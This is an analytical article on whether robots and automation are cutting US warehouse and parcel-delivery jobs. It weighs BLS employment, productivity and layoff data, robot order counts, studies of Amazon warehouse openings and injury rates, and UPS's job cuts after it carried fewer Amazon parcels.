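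Since 2025, New York State has asked employers filing mass-layoff notices whether technological innovation or automation contributed to the cuts. A "yes" would be fairly strong evidence that it did, because a company has little to gain from the attention. The absence of a "yes" is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because an employer can truthfully blame a reorganisation even if AI made it possible, and small layoffs don't require a notice.

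The most widely quoted counts of job cuts come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tallies announced cuts each month by the reason the employer gave. The counts cover the whole country and allow comparisons over time. However, companies later scale back some of the cuts they announce, and a rise in cuts blamed on AI could mean either that AI is replacing more workers or that employers are citing it more often. A single large employer can also shift a month's total. Amazon's 14,000 cuts of October 2025 could be classed as AI cuts based on CRN's headline, or as restructuring based on what Jassy told investors two days later.

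## Warehouse employment as robots spread

Official job counts don't depend on the reasons employers give for layoffs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every month, and one of its categories is warehousing and storage, which covers buildings that store and handle goods but don't sell them. Most of Amazon's fulfilment centres probably fall into this category, because the government classifies each building by the work done there.

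### Jobs since 2020

| Month | Warehousing and storage jobs | Compared with March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 1,342,000 | |
| June 2022 | 1,960,300 | +46% |
| November 2023 | 1,861,000 | +39% |
| June 2026 | 1,845,800 | +38% |
| October 2026 | 1,839,200 | +37% |

The first three figures come from FreightWaves' *Monthly trucking employment report*, which called the 2020 and 2021 growth a "great pandemic hiring binge". The 2026 figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Warehousing and Storage*. The industry still has nearly half a million more jobs than when the pandemic began, but employment has hardly changed since the summer of 2026.

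The size of the fall in employment since 2022 is uncertain because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its older counts. By the table's figures, employment has fallen 6% from its peak month. The yearly averages in the bureau's *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing*, which include later revisions, show it only 1.5% lower in 2025 than in 2022. Employment fell in 2023, recovered part of the loss over the next two years and has since fallen again. Before seasonal adjustment, it went from 1,861,000 jobs in September 2025 to 1,845,500 a year later, a loss of 0.8%.

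The yearly series, which goes back to before Amazon bought Kiva, shows that warehouse employment rose to 2.7 times its 2012 level by 2025, while Amazon deployed a million robots. The robots didn't stop this growth, though they may have slowed it. Amazon's own headcount followed a similar path, rising sharply in 2020 and 2021 and changing little afterwards.

That similarity isn't independent confirmation, because Amazon is such a large part of the industry. Its roughly 800,000 American labourers and operatives would make up 43% of this category if the bureau counted them all in it. Some work in delivery stations that may belong in another category, so the true share is probably lower.

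Job counts can also miss changes in the amount of work. The industry's average working week lengthened from 39.7 hours in June 2026 to 41.8 in September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Warehousing and Storage*. Jobs rose 1% before seasonal adjustment, so total hours worked rose about 6%. Much of the increase may be the usual build-up to the holidays, but it shows that warehouses can add a substantial amount of work with almost the same number of people.

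### Why the productivity figures don't help

Output per hour has fallen sharply in the official figures, although it should have risen if robots were doing more of the work. The table sets 2017 at 100.

| Year | Employment | Output | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 116.6 |
| 2014 | 73.0 | 87.0 | 122.6 |
| 2019 | 119.4 | 104.7 | 90.2 |
| 2022 | 184.6 | 114.7 | 65.6 |
| 2024 | 180.8 | 105.2 | 61.2 |

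The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Productivity for Transportation and Warehousing* implies, if taken literally, that warehouse workers got half as much done per hour in 2024 as in 2014. That is hard to believe, because the industry was buying robots, scanners and better software throughout that period.

The problem is probably how the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures output. It starts with the money warehouses earn, rather than the number of parcels they handle, and adjusts for price changes. Its *Real Sectoral Output for Transportation and Warehousing* also leaves out goods and services that related establishments supply to one another. If a warehouse company charges a shoe brand $10 million a year to ship its orders, that counts as output. If the brand opens its own warehouse to do the same work, the staff's hours count towards the industry's total, but the $10 million may never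 appear in its output. As Amazon and other retailers brought more of this work in-house, hours would have grown much faster than measured output.

Some of the decline could be real, because next-day delivery of a single tube of toothpaste takes more labour per dollar than sending a pallet to a shop. But the series can't separate a real decline from an apparent one, so it isn't useful evidence for or against robots.

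### What the robot orders count

PYMNTS's *Warehouses Buy Robots and Hire Workers at Once* (2026) reported that North American warehouses ordered nearly 18,000 robots worth about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026 while job openings rose. It presented this as evidence against the idea that robots replace workers.

The 18,000 figure covers robot orders from every kind of company, not just warehouse operators. It comes from the Association for Advancing Automation, the robot industry's trade body in North America.

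| 2026 | Robots ordered | Value | Change in units over a year | Change in value over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 9,055 | $543 million | −0.1% | −6.4% |
| Second quarter | 8,940 | $622 million | +4.3% | +21.3% |
| First half | 17,995 | $1.166 billion | +2.0% | +6.6% |

The first-quarter figures are in the Association for Advancing Automation's *Robot Orders Hold Steady in Q1 2026 as Demand Broadens Across Non-Automotive Industries*, and I-Connect007 published the rest. Car makers and their suppliers are among the biggest buyers. Other industries ordered about 5,000 robots in the second quarter, 56% of the total, according to Trailer-Body Builders' *Q2 robot orders increase in Q2 as demand broadens across industries*. These included robots for electronics, food and life sciences, and warehouses bought an unknown share of the remainder.

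The total also can't include most of Amazon's robots. Amazon took about 13 years to deploy its first million, an average of about 77,000 a year, while all the companies in the association's figures together ordered robots at a rate of 36,000 a year. Amazon builds its own robots, and The Robot Report's *Q2 2026 robotics demand increased across industries, reports A3* (2026) describes the orders as industrial robots, which usually means robotic arms rather than the low machines that carry shelves.

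PYMNTS took the faster growth in value as a sign that warehouses were buying more sophisticated, software-driven robots. Orders averaged about $65,000 per robot, up from roughly $62,000 a year earlier. But the average rose from about $60,000 in the first quarter to $70,000 in the second, a jump that a few expensive orders or higher prices could produce.

### Why openings can rise while jobs disappear

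The job openings data have a similar problem because they don't list warehouses separately. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey June 2026* reported an increase of 97,000 openings in transportation, warehousing and utilities combined, a group that includes airlines, bus companies and power stations.

The monthly figures also swing a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026) recorded a fall of 108,000 openings in the same group in November 2025. Revelio Labs' *Job openings by sector*, a private source, counted 380,575 openings in transportation and warehousing in March 2026, 38% fewer than a year before. June's increase does not seem to have signalled an expansion, since warehousing had 6,600 fewer jobs in October than in June.

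Even with perfect data, rising orders and rising openings wouldn't establish that robots create jobs, partly because warehouses have high turnover. PYMNTS put the rate at more than 5%, probably per month, as in the government's survey, which would make it about 60% a year. A warehouse with 1,000 workers would then lose about 50 a month. If robots let it manage with 850, it could cut its workforce by that 15% in about six months without layoffs, while still advertising 25 jobs a month to replace half of those who leave.

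The number of openings also depends on how long jobs stay vacant. The bureau counts positions open on the last business day of the month. If 50 people leave each month and a replacement takes two weeks to find, the count is about 25. If it takes four weeks, the count is about 50, even though the warehouse is no larger and no more people have left. PYMNTS argued that companies are automating the jobs that are hard to fill. If so, a shortage of applicants would raise both openings and robot orders, without either causing the other.

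Growth in the volume of goods can also hide the effect of robots. The example below starts with 1,000 workers and assumes that robots cut the labour per item by 15%.

| Volume of goods | Workers without robots | Workers with robots | Jobs robots removed or avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,000 | 850 | 150 |
| Up 10% | 1,100 | 935 | 165 |
| Up 20% | 1,200 | 1,020 | 180 |

In the last row, the company buys robots and hires 20 more workers, but it would have hired 200 without the robots. This comparison leaves out any extra orders the robots bring in, for instance by making delivery cheaper. With enough extra orders, the company could end up with more workers than it would have had without robots. The argument that robots create jobs depends on this possibility, and testing it requires estimating how many orders would have come anyway.

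The number of private warehouse sites in the United States rose 2.8%, from 23,190 in the second quarter of 2025 to 23,848 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each new site has to hire a crew, which creates openings even if the site is full of robots. Warehouse jobs fell slightly over roughly the same period, so the average site had fewer workers. Automation could explain this, but so could a shift to smaller buildings near cities.

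Layoffs don't suggest that robots are replacing workers on a large scale either. Employers in the combined sector laid off or discharged 80,000 people in September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Layoffs and Discharges*, and between 77,000 and 89,000 in each of the four months before. September's total was 1.1% of the sector's roughly 7.2 million jobs, the same as the monthly rate for the whole economy in December 2025. If robots are reducing warehouse employment, it seems to be mostly because companies don't refill jobs when workers leave.

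### What happens when an Amazon warehouse opens

Economists who want to know what a new warehouse does to an area usually compare places that got one with similar places that didn't, before and after it opened:

effect = change where a warehouse opened − change in similar places without one

If employment rises from 100,000 to 103,000 in the county with the warehouse and from 100,000 to 102,500 in the county without one, the estimated effect is 500 jobs. If the warehouse employs 1,500 people, about 1,000 of those jobs were offset by losses at other employers in the county, which cut jobs or didn't replace workers who left for the warehouse.

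Janelle Jones and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to labour unions, made a comparison of this kind in *Unfulfilled promises* (2018). Counties where Amazon opened a fulfilment centre gained about 30% more warehousing jobs, but their total employment didn't rise. Jones and Zipperer concluded that job losses in other industries had probably cancelled out the gain.

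The rise in warehouse jobs is easier to establish than the lack of a rise in total employment. If warehousing accounts for 2% of a county's jobs, a 30% increase adds 0.6% to its total employment. County employment can easily change that much in a year for unrelated reasons, so a study could miss the gain even if nobody lost a job. Finding no overall gain is therefore good evidence against promises of large spillovers, with each warehouse job creating several others nearby, but weaker evidence that the net effect is exactly zero.

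*Creative Destruction?* by Sudheer Chava, Alexander Oettl, Manpreet Singh and Linghang Zeng used payroll records to track retail workers as a large online retailer opened fulfilment centres in different places at different times. Retail workers in nearby counties lost 2.4% of their income, and hourly workers bore much of the loss. Shops in those counties also sold less and employed fewer people.

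These two results are reasonably compatible. One concerns all jobs in a county and the other concerns shop workers' earnings, and a county can gain warehouse jobs while its shop assistants lose hours. Where studies of warehouse openings do conflict, a likely reason is that they use different comparisons. Amazon chooses places with good roads and available workers, and if those places were growing anyway, researchers who make a careless comparison will attribute that growth to the warehouse.

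A second problem remains whichever counties are compared. A fulfilment centre also ships to shoppers in surrounding counties, so shops lose sales in the places researchers use for comparison. This makes the host county look better than it should. If online shopping cuts retail employment by 1% in both the host and comparison counties, the estimated effect on retail is zero.

This evidence does not isolate the effect of robots on employment. A fulfilment centre brings jobs to its county whether or not it has robots, and an estimate of the jobs it adds reflects the growth of online shopping, the building's location and its machines together.

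### What happens when a warehouse adds robots

The closest comparison of robotic and conventional warehouses is *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), a study of injury records from Amazon's fulfilment centres by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiran Ravindran. Severe injuries were about 40% lower at the robotic sites, while less severe ones were about 77% higher.

Both changes make sense given how the robots affected the work. Robots based on Kiva's ended the long walks and some of the heavy pushing, so workers had fewer chances to fall or strain their backs. The robots also left workers standing at stations, reaching and twisting for hours as pods arrived continuously.

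The net effect depends on how common each kind of injury was initially. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 4.8 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time warehousing workers in 2024, including 1.5 that caused workers to miss days of work. The other 3.3 were less serious. If the 1.5 represent severe injuries, the two percentages would change the rates as follows.

| | Typical warehouse | After applying the study's changes |
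|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Less severe | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Total | 4.8 | 6.7 |

Total injuries rise by 40%, although the worst injuries become much rarer. A claim by Amazon that robots made its warehouses safer and a claim by a union that they injured more people could therefore both be true. The calculation is only an illustration, since the industry's rate already includes Amazon's robotic sites.

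The result applies to robots that bring shelves to people. A robot that stows and picks items, such as Vulcan, would take over the repetitive reaching, and Shreveport's stations present containers at a comfortable height. Both might reduce the less severe injuries, but the gain could be small if people are left handling the fullest bins and the awkward items at the old pace.

The better evidence on staffing comes from factories. Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found in *Robots and Firms* (2021) that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots raised output by 20% to 25% within four years and employment by about 10%. Competitors that didn't adopt them lost jobs. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied whole local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered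 the share of people with a job by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

A company with robots can take orders from its rivals and hire workers to fill them, while the rivals cut more jobs than it adds. A visitor to that company alone would see robots and new workers arriving together, as PYMNTS described. Warehouses may not behave like car factories, and parcels can't be imported as easily as cars. But even if Amazon's representative is right that a robotic warehouse keeps its thousand workers, that wouldn't show whether a competing warehouse without robots keeps its own.

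### UPS

UPS, the American parcel company, cut more front-line jobs than Amazon cut corporate ones. On 28 October 2025, the day Amazon announced its first 14,000 cuts, UPS said it had eliminated about 48,000 jobs that year. About 34,000 were in operations (drivers and parcel handlers), and 14,000 were mainly in management. It had also closed 93 buildings. In January 2026 UPS said it would cut up to 30,000 more operational jobs that year, mostly by not replacing people who left and by offering drivers money to leave, and would close another 24 buildings in the first half.

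The main reason UPS gave was that it was carrying fewer parcels for Amazon, its largest customer. In January 2025 UPS had agreed to cut Amazon's volume by more than half by mid-2026, because it earned little on those parcels. Its chief executive, Carol Tomé, put the reduction at about a million parcels a day in 2025, with another million to follow in 2026.

The number of parcels UPS delivers per employee helps to estimate roughly how much of the cuts this explains. In 2024 UPS delivered about 22 million parcels a day with about 490,000 employees, or about 45 per employee.

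| | Parcels a day | Jobs at 45 parcels each |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in 2025 | 1 million | 22,000 |
| Planned reduction in 2026 | 1 million | 22,000 |
| Both years | 2 million | 44,000 |
| Operational jobs cut or to be cut | | 64,000 |

By this estimate, the lost parcels account for about two-thirds of the operational cuts, leaving perhaps 20,000 jobs, possibly more, for automation and everything else. The average is crude because UPS's staff include pilots, mechanics and office workers. Amazon's parcels may also have needed less handling than others, which would lower the parcels' share of the cuts.

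Automation did play a part. UPS had been planning since 2024 to close about 200 buildings over several years and automate many of those it kept, with machinery including conveyors and scanners that sort parcels without anyone reading the labels, and robotic arms that load and unload them. Closing an old building and sending its parcels to an automated one removes the jobs of people who sorted by hand. But losing two million parcels a day would have given UPS reason to close some buildings even without automation. The lower volume also made automation easier, because the automated sites had room for parcels from the closed ones.

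The method for judging layoff claims gives a clearer answer for UPS than for Amazon's offices, because UPS's volume of work is roughly known and it fell. Much of that work moved elsewhere, since customers still get their Amazon parcels, many now probably from drivers who work for Amazon's contractors.

The national figures fit that account. Employment among couriers and messengers, the category that includes UPS, rose from 1,034,000 in September 2025 to 1,041,300 in September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while UPS was cutting staff. Within the category, courier and express companies had 18,300 fewer jobs in August 2026 than in September 2025, while local messenger and delivery firms had 15,400 more. Some of these changes are seasonal because the months differ, and Amazon's contractors could be in either group. The drivers who left UPS had union contracts and some of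 the best pay in the trade, which a job with a small delivery firm is unlikely to match.
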